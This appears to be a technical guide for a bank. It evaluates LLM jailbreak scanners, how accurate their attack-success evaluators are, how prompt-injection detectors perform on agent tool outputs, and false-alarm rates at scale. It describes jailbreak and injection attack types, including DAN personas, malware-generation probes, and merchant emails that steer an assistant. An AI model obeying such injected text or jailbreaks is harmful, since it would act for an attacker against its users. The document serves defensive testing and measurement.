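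Promptfoo was not among the four, but Brokman and colleagues describe it as a fuzz-testing framework, which sends a system many varied inputs to find those that make it fail. Developers can use it early in a project and later for monitoring. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* warns that ASR, the main metric, can shift by 50 percentage points or more depending on what counts as an attempt, what counts as a success and which prompts are used.

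### What Brokman and colleagues measured

The researchers, all at Fujitsu, ran the four scanners against Command R, LLaMA 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o, using about 5,000 prompts. To check the evaluators, they labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand. For each scanner and type of attack, the table shows the lowest and highest figures across the four models. The margin of error is the researchers' measure of how unreliable the evaluator was.

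| Scanner and attack type | Prompts | Reported ASR | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreak | 802 | 39–73% | 10.7–17.2% |
| garak, gradient-based | 41 | 36–51% | 0.05–0.2% |
| garak, context and continuation | 2,852 | 11–25% | 13.2–26.4% |
| garak, code generation | 252 | 46–82% | 14.5–18.3% |
| PyRIT, jailbreak | 310 | 7–30% | 0.01–15.8% |
| PyRIT, multi-turn | 20 | 9–45% | 0.1–22.7% |
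| Giskard, jailbreak | 90 | 8–57% | 3.1–12.6% |
| Giskard, context and continuation | 100 | 16–40% | 0.2–15.6% |
| CyberSecEval, code generation | 757 | 10–20% | 18.1–19.8% |
| CyberSecEval, jailbreak | 251 | 45–51% | 10.7–14.3% |

Some margins of error are larger than the success rates they apply to. For example, CyberSecEval reported a 10% success rate for its code-generation attacks on Command R, with a margin of error of 19.3%.

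The largest margin was 26.4%, for garak's context and continuation attacks on Command R. Brokman and colleagues write that garak's maximum margin of 26% corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. The most natural reading is that the evaluator missed 37% of the attacks that had succeeded in garak's worst category. The figure would then be a false-negative rate, not the share of all replies that garak misjudged or an average across scanners. But the paper gives no formula for getting from 26% to 37%, and elsewhere it uses the looser phrase "misclassification of an attack", so the 37% is best quoted as a worst case with an uncertain definition.

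The 90 labelled prompts behind this worst case may not represent the category well either. They came from two garak attacks, Goodside and Misleading, but the paper's only example of a garak attack in the category is a third, Continuation. A later study found garak's default evaluator reliable on Continuation and almost always wrong on Misleading. If the same was true in 2024, the error across all 2,852 prompts could have been much lower than 26.4%.

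Several of the smallest margins look like misprints. PyRIT's multi-turn margin is 0.1% on one model, but the researchers labelled only 45 such conversations, so a single mistake would be 2.2%. These figures may be fractions printed as percentages, in which case 0.1% should be 10%. That would affect the paper's conclusion that PyRIT had the most reliable evaluators. The simple average of the printed margins is 8.1% for PyRIT and 8.8% for Giskard. With the suspicious values multiplied by 100, Giskard has the lower average, at 11.2% against PyRIT's 12.3%.

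The researchers also left out replies whose outcome was unclear, which probably made every evaluator look better than it would on a full set. The scanner versions date from the second half of 2024, so the figures don't describe any scanner the bank would install today. Even so, the results show why it is risky to compare scanners by attack success rate. On GPT-4o, the four scanners reported jailbreak success rates of 55% (garak), 49% (CyberSecEval), 9% (PyRIT) and 8% (Giskard). Brokman and colleagues take garak's high rates as a sign that its attacks are better, which may be partly true, but each rate also depends on the scanner's own evaluator.

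### Whether the evaluators have improved

The later Fujitsu study, *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), ran 25 attack categories from a newer version of garak, 0.13.2, against three models. Two evaluators then judged the same 23,000 or so prompts and replies: garak's default evaluator for each category, usually based on rules, and the language model Grok-4.1. Since the replies were identical, any difference in the ASR came from the evaluators.

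Garak's evaluators and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. To find out which was right, Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a verifier. Across those 22 categories, garak's evaluators agreed with the verifier 72% of the time on average, and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time. Agreement varied widely between categories, as these five show.

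| garak category | What the attack tries to do | Default evaluator correct | Grok-4.1 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Get the model to support a false claim | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | Get the model to write malicious code | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Topic | Draw the model into a controversial subject | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| DAN | Get the model to adopt a persona without rules | 65.7% | 92.3% |
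| Leak Replay | Get the model to repeat its training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |

An evaluator that is right 2% of the time would be right 98% of the time if its verdicts were reversed, so it and the verifier were probably using different definitions of success. On the Topic attack, neither evaluator did much better than chance, which suggests that the attack lacks a clear criterion for success.

Switching the evaluator in every category to Grok-4.1 added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing only the few worst evaluators cost 15 cents and raised accuracy from 72% to 82%. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements and fell slightly with further ones, because the default evaluators were better in some of the remaining categories.

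The 72% and 89% figures measure agreement with another language model, not with people. The verifier matched the first author's labels on 93% of the 200 replies Erez and colleagues checked. This is reasonable support, but Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 may make some of the same mistakes, which would make Grok-4.1 look more accurate than it is. The 72% also excludes the three categories where the evaluators mostly agreed, so garak's overall accuracy was probably a little higher.

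garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* sets out how its developers now test its detectors against labelled replies, some of them labelled by people and some by models. It ranks detectors by F1 and adds a confidence interval when there are at least 50 samples. Not all detectors have a score, so an engineer should look up the ones a scan will use before reading its results.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much worse result for model-based evaluators. The study collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four models under five kinds of attack, and compared them with the verdicts of four published judge models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than guessing. The area under the ROC curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. For one judge, JailJudge, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks on Llama-3.1-8B.

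The way the researchers chose the replies partly explains this. They asked people to label only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The judges were therefore tested on difficult cases, and they would make far fewer errors in a scan where most replies are short refusals. Even among the flagged replies, people rated only 1,437 (about 22%) as harmful. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

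These false alarms add up when an attack makes many attempts. One of the five attacks, Best-of-N, sends slightly altered versions of the same request, up to 10,000 times in this study, and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply. In one comparison it had the highest ASR, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that people had confirmed. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless reply, the chance that it flags at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

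### Correcting a reported rate

If the bank knows how often an evaluator is wrong, it can estimate the true ASR from the reported one. To do this, it needs the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the evaluator marks as successes (its true-positive rate), and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it marks as failures (one minus its false-positive rate).

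The observed rate is a mixture of correct and false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Rearranging gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, and the scanner reports a 30% attack success rate, the estimated true rate is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.65, or about 38%. In a scan of 1,000 attempts, that means about 385 attacks succeeded. The evaluator flagged about 270 of them, along with about 31 of the 615 failed attempts, for a total of about 300. The reported rate is about 8 percentage points too low, even though about 90% of the flags are correct.

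The correction doesn't work for a very poor evaluator. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, as they would for the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so a small change in the observed rate produces a large change in the estimate. The formula can also give a negative estimate. With the same assumed error rates, an observed ASR of 3% becomes −3%, because false alarms alone should have produced 5%. The bank could then conclude only that the true rate is probably low, or that its figure for specificity is wrong.

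The correction can also fail, less obviously, when the error rates were measured on a different model. Say the bank measured a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 on its old model, then switched to one that refuses in a chattier style, which lowers the evaluator's specificity to 0.80. If 10% of attacks on the new model succeed, the scanner will report 0.70 × 10% + 0.20 × 90% = 25%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 31%, which is about three times the true rate and further from it than the uncorrected figure.

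An evaluator's error rate can differ between models. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of a model's output raised the false-negative rate of common safety judges by up to 0.24 on the same dataset. Error rates also differ between attack types. In the garak results, a single correction for the whole scan would have combined an evaluator that was right 2% of the time with others that were almost always right.

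### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how an evaluator can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, half of the attacks succeed on each system, and the evaluator is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, its errors are mostly missed attacks (sensitivity 0.76, specificity 0.84), so it reports a 46% success rate. On the second, they are mostly false alarms (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70), so it reports 60%. Because equal accuracy does not make the reported rates comparable, they recommend that testers report an evaluator's performance separately for each target and each attack method.

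A perfect evaluator wouldn't make all rates comparable either. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack got 392 replies to each request and counted as successful if the best one was harmful, while the older attack got a single reply. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. When the researchers repeated unaltered requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes a model's replies more random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best specialised attack in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different evaluator.

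Some requests in a published test set weren't harmful, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. A model that answers it probably hasn't broken any rule, but the scan records a successful attack.

garak's *Calibration* offers a partial solution to the problem of interpreting a single rate. garak compares the target's score on each probe and detector with those of a set of recent models, and reports how many standard deviations the target is above or below their average. This shows whether a result is unusual. It doesn't show whether the result is acceptable, since a target can score well above average on an attack that defeats nearly every model. It also leaves some evaluator error in place. If a detector misreads the bank's assistant more often than it misreads the other models, the assistant will look worse than it is. garak's developers add that frequent updates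 to the comparison set make it hard to compare one run with another.

The bank's safest comparison is between two scans that use the same scanner version, prompts, number of attempts and evaluator. Even then, someone should check whether the evaluator is equally accurate for both targets.

### What to label by hand

Before anyone reads the replies, the bank should read the prompts and discard any that its assistant may properly answer. It should also write down what counts as a success, including whether it is a tip if the assistant names no shares but says that technology funds have done well lately. Two people should then apply the rule separately, without seeing the evaluator's verdict, to find out whether it is clear enough. They should count the replies they can't decide on instead of dropping them.

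The bank needs to read a random sample of the replies that the evaluator flagged and a random sample of those it passed. The flagged replies are fewer and look more urgent, but reading them reveals only false alarms, because any missed attacks are among the replies that passed.

Suppose a scan of 1,000 attempts produces 300 flagged replies and 700 unflagged ones, and staff read 100 from each group. In these samples, 90 of the flagged replies and 16 of the unflagged ones are real successes. Scaled up, that is 270 successes among the flagged replies and 112 among the unflagged ones, so the true attack success rate (ASR) is about 38%. This estimate needs no correction formula and no assumption about how the evaluator performs elsewhere. The uncertainty is roughly 5 points either way, and nearly all of it comes from the unflagged group, so reading more unflagged replies would reduce it most.

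From the same labels, the bank can calculate the evaluator's sensitivity, 270 / 382 or 71%, and use it in later scans of the same assistant. Dividing 90 by the 106 successes that staff saw would give 85%, which is too high because staff read a third of the flagged replies but only a seventh of the others.

An overall figure could still hide one evaluator that fails completely. Labelling 200 replies for each of 25 attack types would mean reading 5,000, so the bank has to choose which types to label. A sensible method, used by Erez and colleagues, is to run a second evaluator over the stored replies and start with the attack types where the two disagree most. Both evaluators can be wrong even when they agree, so the bank should also label the attacks that would hurt it most, such as any that could reveal a customer's balance, regardless of the evaluators' results.

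A scan that reports no successes needs the same check. If staff read 100 randomly chosen replies and find no real successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

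## Whether a detector's benchmark score predicts its behaviour in an application

A scan might show the bank that a line in a merchant's email can steer its assistant. One of the easiest responses is to put a detector between the tools and the assistant, because this does not require changing the language model. The bank would probably compare the free detectors by their scores on public benchmarks.

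Washington University in St. Louis' *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* reports that a detector called PIGuard came first when Mozilla AI tested several open-source guardrails. John Dickerson, Mozilla AI's chief executive, wrote that PIGuard was effective against indirect injections in the email and table parts of a benchmark called BIPIA. Mozilla AI's account, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, warns that developers did not build most existing guardrails to protect agents, assistants that carry out tasks by calling tools. Dickerson's statement covers only BIPIA, so a bank that installed PIGuard because of it would be assuming that the result also holds for the bank's own tools.

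In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested whether a detector's benchmark score predicts its behaviour in an application. Liu ran fifteen detectors on BIPIA and on two benchmarks that simulate agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and also tried two general-purpose language models as judges.

### Building a test from correct tool calls

To count false alarms, a tester needs tool outputs that are certain to be harmless. Logs from a live application are unsuitable because they may contain unnoticed attacks. Liu instead used AgentDojo, which simulates office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and lists the tool calls that solve each task. Liu ran those calls with no language model and no attacks in place, and saved what the tools returned. This gave 339 outputs from 97 tasks, all harmless by construction.

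To produce the injected outputs, Liu placed an attack in every part of the simulated environment that an outsider could write to, such as the description of a calendar event, and ran the same calls again. Outputs that differed from the clean run counted as injected, and the rest as harmless. In a banking task, a list of payments might change because the attacker wrote one of the payment references, but the message confirming a new password would not. Runs with three attack wordings produced 432 injected outputs and 585 harmless ones.

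Liu first tried the more obvious method, searching each output for the attack text. AgentDojo breaks long text into new lines when it formats an output, so the search missed every copy of one multi-line attack and labelled those outputs harmless. A detector that correctly flagged them would have appeared to raise false alarms.

τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and its tools return records in a different format (JSON, where AgentDojo uses YAML). It has no attacks of its own. Liu took 62 from a collection called InjecAgent and added them to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. The result was 1,533 harmless outputs and 584 injected ones. The BIPIA test used 1,200 harmless emails, tables and code answers, and 2,435 with attacks inserted.

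No language model took part in the replay, so the test measures only whether the detector flags an output, not whether an assistant would have obeyed the injected text.

### Detection rankings barely transfer

Harmless outputs far outnumber attacks in normal use, so Liu compared the detectors by their true-positive rate (TPR) at the threshold where each has a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. The table gives this TPR for seven of the fifteen detectors, and its last two columns give the FPR on clean tool outputs at each detector's default threshold. All figures are percentages.

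| Detector | BIPIA, TPR | AgentDojo, TPR | τ-bench, TPR | AgentDojo, default FPR | τ-bench, default FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 29.5 | 11.0 |
| Sheltron | 57.2 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Prismor | 4.0 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 6.5 | 46.2 |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
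| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 30.1 | 66.9 |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo, while Wolf Defender ranked twelfth on BIPIA and second on AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs led both agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms, but caught little more than a third of the injections in BIPIA.

Liu measured how well the rankings agree with Kendall's τ, a statistic unrelated to τ-bench. It takes every possible pair of detectors and checks whether two benchmarks put the pair in the same order:

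τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The 15 detectors ranked on both BIPIA and AgentDojo form 105 pairs. The two rankings agree on the order of 53 pairs and disagree on 52, so τ is 1/105, or about 0.01. Knowing which of two detectors did better on BIPIA therefore predicts which did better on AgentDojo about as well as a coin toss.

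The two agent benchmarks rank 67 pairs of detectors in the same order and 38 in the opposite order, which gives a τ of 0.28. This figure is fairly uncertain because, with only fifteen detectors, unrelated rankings would often produce a τ of 0.2 in either direction by chance. The result is therefore compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. Prismor and Sheltron each did well on one benchmark and poorly on the other.

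Akinrele and Gowda (2026) reached a similar conclusion using different data in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. They compared several families of detector and found that the best one changed with the test set. Neural networks did best overall, but a simple model that uses only words stayed competitive on harmless prompts that resemble injections.

PIGuard's 2.1% detection rate on AgentDojo was measured at a higher threshold than its default, which caught 73.1% of the same injections. The default threshold also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs in the same test, often with very high scores. In one banking task, a tool returned a message saying only that the password had been updated, and PIGuard gave it the maximum score of 1.00. A threshold high enough to let such messages through also lets nearly all the attacks through. On BIPIA the harmless texts scored low, so PIGuard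 could have a low FPR and a high TPR at the same threshold.

### False-positive rankings transfer better

When Liu ranked the detectors by how often they flagged clean tool outputs, the rankings from the two agent benchmarks agreed much more closely, with a τ of 0.67. The bank could therefore learn something about a detector's false alarms from a benchmark that uses different tools and a different format.

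A detector's ranking transfers between datasets better than its false-positive rate. Prismor flagged 6.5% of clean outputs on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench, while the rate for Prompt Guard 1, an older detector, fell from 31.9% to 4.8%. The bank could use a public benchmark to rule out the worst detectors but would have to measure the false-positive rate on its own data.

A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary prose is a poor guide to its rate in an application. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of the clean tool outputs in AgentDojo. A task usually needs several tool calls, and one flagged output is enough to stop it. AgentDojo's tasks average 3.5 outputs each. If each output had an independent 30% chance of a false alarm, about 71% of tasks would stop. In the test, ProtectAI v2 stopped 69.1%.

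Part of the problem is how the input is formatted. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate (FPR) at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its true positive rate hardly changed. Sheltron accepts a tag for the source of a text, and changing this tag from "other" to "tool result" lowered its FPR on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. An engineer could make either change in an afternoon, but neither is enough to make a poor detector good. Without the field names, PIGuard still detected only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% FPR.

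### What the detectors had seen in training

Two detectors have training data that outsiders can inspect, and Liu searched both for text from the benchmarks.

PIGuard's training data contains 1,116 complete emails, tables and code answers from BIPIA, some with attacks inserted. BIPIA's designers divided its attacks into a training half and a test half. A search of this data found 65 of the training half's 75 text attacks and none from the test half, so PIGuard's developers had followed normal practice. PIGuard's score of 95.1% comes only from attacks it had not seen. Including the attacks it had seen raises the score to just 97.9%, so memorised attacks explain little of it. A better explanation is that the test inputs look like the training inputs, because the same generator made both halves and the attacks appear in the same kinds of document.

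InjecAgent allowed a more direct comparison because PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of its 62 attacks, though as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. In the τ-bench test, where all 62 attacks appear inside product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the nine new attacks. Having seen the wording gave it no visible advantage when the surrounding text was different, but with so few new attacks, a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

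Horizon-Labs, by contrast, did best on both agent benchmarks. Its developers trained it partly on five public datasets of attacks planted in documents and tool responses, but Liu found no attacks from BIPIA or InjecAgent in those datasets, and none of AgentDojo's attack templates. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles that of their training inputs, and that this resemblance matters more than whether they have seen the attack strings.

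The conclusion fits these two detectors well but the others less well. According to its documentation, Sheltron was trained on agent-style inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections. The documentation for Meta's Prompt Guard 2 mentions no such training, yet the larger version caught 69.4%. Liu suggests that a detector trained on users' prompts can recognise AgentDojo's attacks because they are blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions, much like direct injections. This is plausible, but it means the form of the attack matters as well as the form of the surrounding document. The detectors also differ in age, size and the length of text they can read, and the study didn't vary these one at a time. The search covered only exact copies, so Horizon-Labs may have seen paraphrases.

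The study is a single-author preprint. Liu discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text under the author's direction. The code is public. All the attacks are static, and an attacker who adapted to a detector would get past it more often. Liu also set each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used for the test, an advantage the bank wouldn't have. On AgentDojo, 1% of 585 outputs is about six, so a few unusual outputs can move the threshold a long way. This is why one judge model's TPR of 55.3% has a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%.

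These weaknesses are a good reason to ignore the gap between Wolf Defender's 73.8% and Prismor's 72.2% on AgentDojo. They don't explain PIGuard's fall from 95.1% to 2.1%, because both figures come from the same procedure and the interval around the lower one only reaches 4.4%.

### Holding out a whole dataset

The audit could cover only detectors with public training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper from the company Zenity, Fomin (2026) approached the same problem by choosing exactly what data to train new classifiers on.

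Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts included harmful requests and jailbreaks as well as injections. Each classifier was a linear probe, which takes the numbers inside a language model as it processes a text and combines them into one score.

The usual test for such a classifier is cross-validation. The tester splits the texts into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. Every part contains texts from every dataset, so a classifier tested on an email from the Enron collection, a large set of real office emails, has already been trained on thousands of other Enron emails. Fomin instead trained on all the datasets but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

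The probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an area under the ROC curve of 0.996 under cross-validation, but only 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so the share of such pairs in the wrong order rose about 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. On four language models, the area fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

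An average score can hide poor results on the datasets that matter to a particular company. All the Enron emails in the collection are harmless. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. (The two tests used different samples.) The bank's assistant reads a lot of email, and the bank's own emails were not in anyone's training data, so 17.4% is probably the better guide to how often the probe would wrongly flag them.

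The likely reason for the drop is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. Six contain only malicious texts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can often label a text correctly by recognising its source instead of detecting an attack. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the source, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. But removing the internal features that seemed most specific to particular datasets hardly changed the results, and Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts caused the drop. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

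The result applies to classifiers that Fomin trained, and a released detector might do better or worse. It also depends on the choice of datasets. If two of them were produced by the same method, holding out one would still leave similar examples in the training data, and the measured drop would be too small.

Two other studies report large falls on new data, but the causes are less clear. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails that screen for harmful requests. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, was 91.0% accurate on public benchmark prompts but only 33.8% accurate on 145 new ones. Young suggests that the public prompts had leaked into its training data. But many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as research or business problems, so they may just have been harder. The size of the fall also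 varied widely between guardrails, with Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B losing only 6.5 percentage points.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on an unseen one. The unseen benchmark consists of harmful and harmless requests, not prompt injections. Fomin found that ProtectAI v2 flagged 73.6% of jailbreaks but none of the plainly harmful requests. The score of 0.000 is therefore poor evidence of memorisation, since it may only mean that the detector ignores a kind of text its developers never meant it to flag.

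### Judges, and the wording of the question

Instead of using a trained detector, the bank could ask a general-purpose language model whether each email contains an injection. Fomin tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 texts, using four versions of the instructions.

| Instructions to the judge | TPR on indirect injections | FPR on harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request to classify the text | 11.0% | 1.4% |
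| Mentions indirect injection by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Tells the model to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

With the same model and texts, changing only the prompt's wording moved the TPR from 11% to 93%. Some of that range reflects a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, since the last version also flagged many more harmless texts, including 91.1% of the harmless emails taken from BIPIA. But naming the attack reduced both missed attacks and false alarms, so a better prompt can also make the judge more accurate. A published TPR for a judge is therefore of little use without the exact prompt.

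Liu gave both judges the user's request and the tool output, and had them decide whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At a 1% false positive rate, the judges caught between 54% and 78% of the injections on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors. On BIPIA they caught no more than 15%. The training data for one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, ended six months before AgentDojo came out, so the model can't have memorised that benchmark. Liu used a single prompt, and given Fomin's results, another wording could have changed these figures a lot.

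Both studies used small models that are now fairly old. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested newer models on web pages, with each page shown in several text forms. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, had the highest F1 in every form, at about 91%, but it flagged 14–15% of the harmless pages. The ranking of the other strong models changed with the text form.

The study also compared how each model classified a page with what it did when it used the page for a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the separate detection test. A high detection score for the bank's model would therefore not show that the assistant built on it resists injections.

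### What an informative benchmark would contain

A benchmark for the bank should use the text its detector will screen, in the same format. Liu's replay method would work here. Engineers could set up a test copy of the bank's systems with invented customers, record the correct tool calls for a few hundred typical requests, and save their results. They could then put attacks into the fields that outsiders control, such as merchants' names and the bodies of emails, and run the calls again. They should set the threshold on one part of the harmless outputs and measure the detector on another.

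Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, measured how much a prompt's format can affect a detector. Their best detector had an F1 of 0.988 on test data from the same sources as its training data. It flagged 38% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless prompts, mostly about security and AI. When they reformatted prompts from that set, for example by wrapping them in JSON or surrounding them with other text, it flagged 81%. Both rates are far higher than the bank should expect on ordinary messages, but the increase came largely from changes that did not alter the prompts' meaning.

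The test texts should also come from sources that weren't used in training. Shire and Kim tried to reduce the false alarms by training their detectors on more harmless prompts that look suspicious. This nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts they had written in a similar style, but most remained on prompts from public collections. Testing only on their own prompts would have suggested that the problem was solved. Comet, a company that offers its own detector, likewise trusts only scores on attacks that come from a different source than the training data. If a detector's developer won't disclose its training data, the safest test uses attacks and documents the bank has written itself, because they can't have entered the training data through a public benchmark.

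Results should be reported separately for each kind of text and attack, because a single score can combine opposite failures that the bank would need to fix in different ways. One of Shire and Kim's detectors caught 99% of attacks in legal text but flagged a quarter of the harmless passages. In text about code, it flagged only 3% of harmless passages but missed more than half the attacks.

The attacker's goal also matters. All of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also includes attacks that change how the assistant answers the user's own question. These are closer to the bank example, where the merchant uses a line in an email to make the assistant praise a shop. At a 1% FPR on BIPIA, Sheltron caught 87% of these attacks and the judge based on Qwen2.5-7B caught 1%. Attacks that ask for an unrelated, harmless task were even harder to detect.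 PIGuard, which had been trained on BIPIA inputs, caught 93% of them, and the next best detector caught 39%. If the bank chose Horizon-Labs for its 82.2% on AgentDojo, it would have some evidence about the risk of a fraudulent payment but very little about whether the detector would catch the merchant's line.

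## False alarms, thresholds and delay at production volume

Even a detector that suits the bank's own emails and records will process far more harmless texts than attacks. Most test sets contain about as many of each, so they don't reflect this imbalance. Suppose a detector has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 70% and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. On a test set of 100 attacks and 100 harmless texts, it flags 70 attacks and one harmless text. Its accuracy is 84.5% and its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 99% (70 of 71).

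Now suppose the bank screens one million texts a day and one in 10,000 is hostile, which makes 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless texts:

- Attacks caught: 70% × 100 = 70
- False alarms: 1% × 999,900 = 9,999
- Precision: 70 / (70 + 9,999) ≈ 0.7%

The same detector now raises 143 false alarms for every attack it catches. Its accuracy has gone up to 99.0%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.99%. If p is the share of texts that are hostile, then:

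precision = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

When attacks are this rare, a higher TPR barely improves precision. Catching 99 of the 100 attacks would raise precision only to 1.0%, while cutting the FPR to 0.1% would raise it to 6.5%. For half the flags to be correct, the FPR would have to be about 0.007%, or one false alarm in 14,000 harmless texts. Few published tests are large enough to confirm such a rate. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 43,000 harmless texts, its true FPR could still be as high as 0.007%.

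The attack rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the bank's true rate could be much higher or lower. Shire and Kim calculated that their best detector's precision would be 89% if one text in ten were an attack, 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000.

Precision also depends on what the harmless texts are like. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors that read a record of an agent's actions and flag signs that an attacker has taken control. At an attack rate of 2%, one detector had a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. Its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless records were ordinary and 3.9% when all were difficult.

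### From false alarms to stopped tasks

Because one flagged text can stop a whole task, customers will notice the share of tasks stopped more than the share of texts flagged.

A harmless text gets past the detector with probability 1 − FPR. If the errors are independent, n harmless texts all get past it with probability (1 − FPR)ⁿ, so:

share of harmless tasks stopped = 1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ

With a false positive rate of 1%, the bank would stop 4.9% of harmless tasks that involve five texts, 18% of those with 20 and 39% of those with 50. It would need a rate of about 0.1% to stop no more than 1% of harmless tasks with ten texts.

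The formula comes close to the share that Liu measured for ProtectAI v2 on AgentDojo, where tasks average 3.5 outputs. It is less accurate for two other detectors with similar false-positive rates.

| Detector | FPR per output | Tasks stopped, predicted | Tasks stopped, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |

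The prediction is 11 points too high for PIGuard and 20 points too high for Prompt Guard 1, possibly because tasks differ in length. If half the tasks had one output and half had six, the average would still be 3.5, but a detector with an FPR of 30.1% would stop only 59% of the tasks. However, all three detectors ran on the same 97 tasks, so differences in length should have affected them about equally.

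Correlated errors are a more likely explanation for most of the gap. If the format of one kind of record triggers false alarms, the detector will flag several outputs in each task that uses such records and none in many other tasks. The same number of false alarms then stops fewer tasks.

This lowers the total but concentrates the harm. A detector usually gives the same text the same score every time, so a customer with a wrongly flagged email on file will fail at every attempt, whereas trying again could work if the errors were independent. If a large merchant uses the flagged wording in all its receipts, the bank could stop thousands of customers' requests on the same morning.

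### When no threshold satisfies both requirements

The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold. In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim tested how much this helps on 1,472 deliberately difficult harmless prompts. They took 872 from public collections of chats and instructions and wrote the other 600. A second person independently labelled 200 of the prompts and agreed in 199 cases on whether the prompt was harmless.

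The benchmark measures a detector's F1 on ordinary test data and its FPR on these difficult prompts. Shire and Kim trained two neural networks, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, and a simpler model based on word counts, five times each. They tried thresholds across the whole range, but none gave any model both an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10% on the difficult prompts. With F1 held at 0.95 or above, the lowest FPR on the public prompts averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and was 24.1% for the word-count model. The lowest in any single training run was 12.3%.

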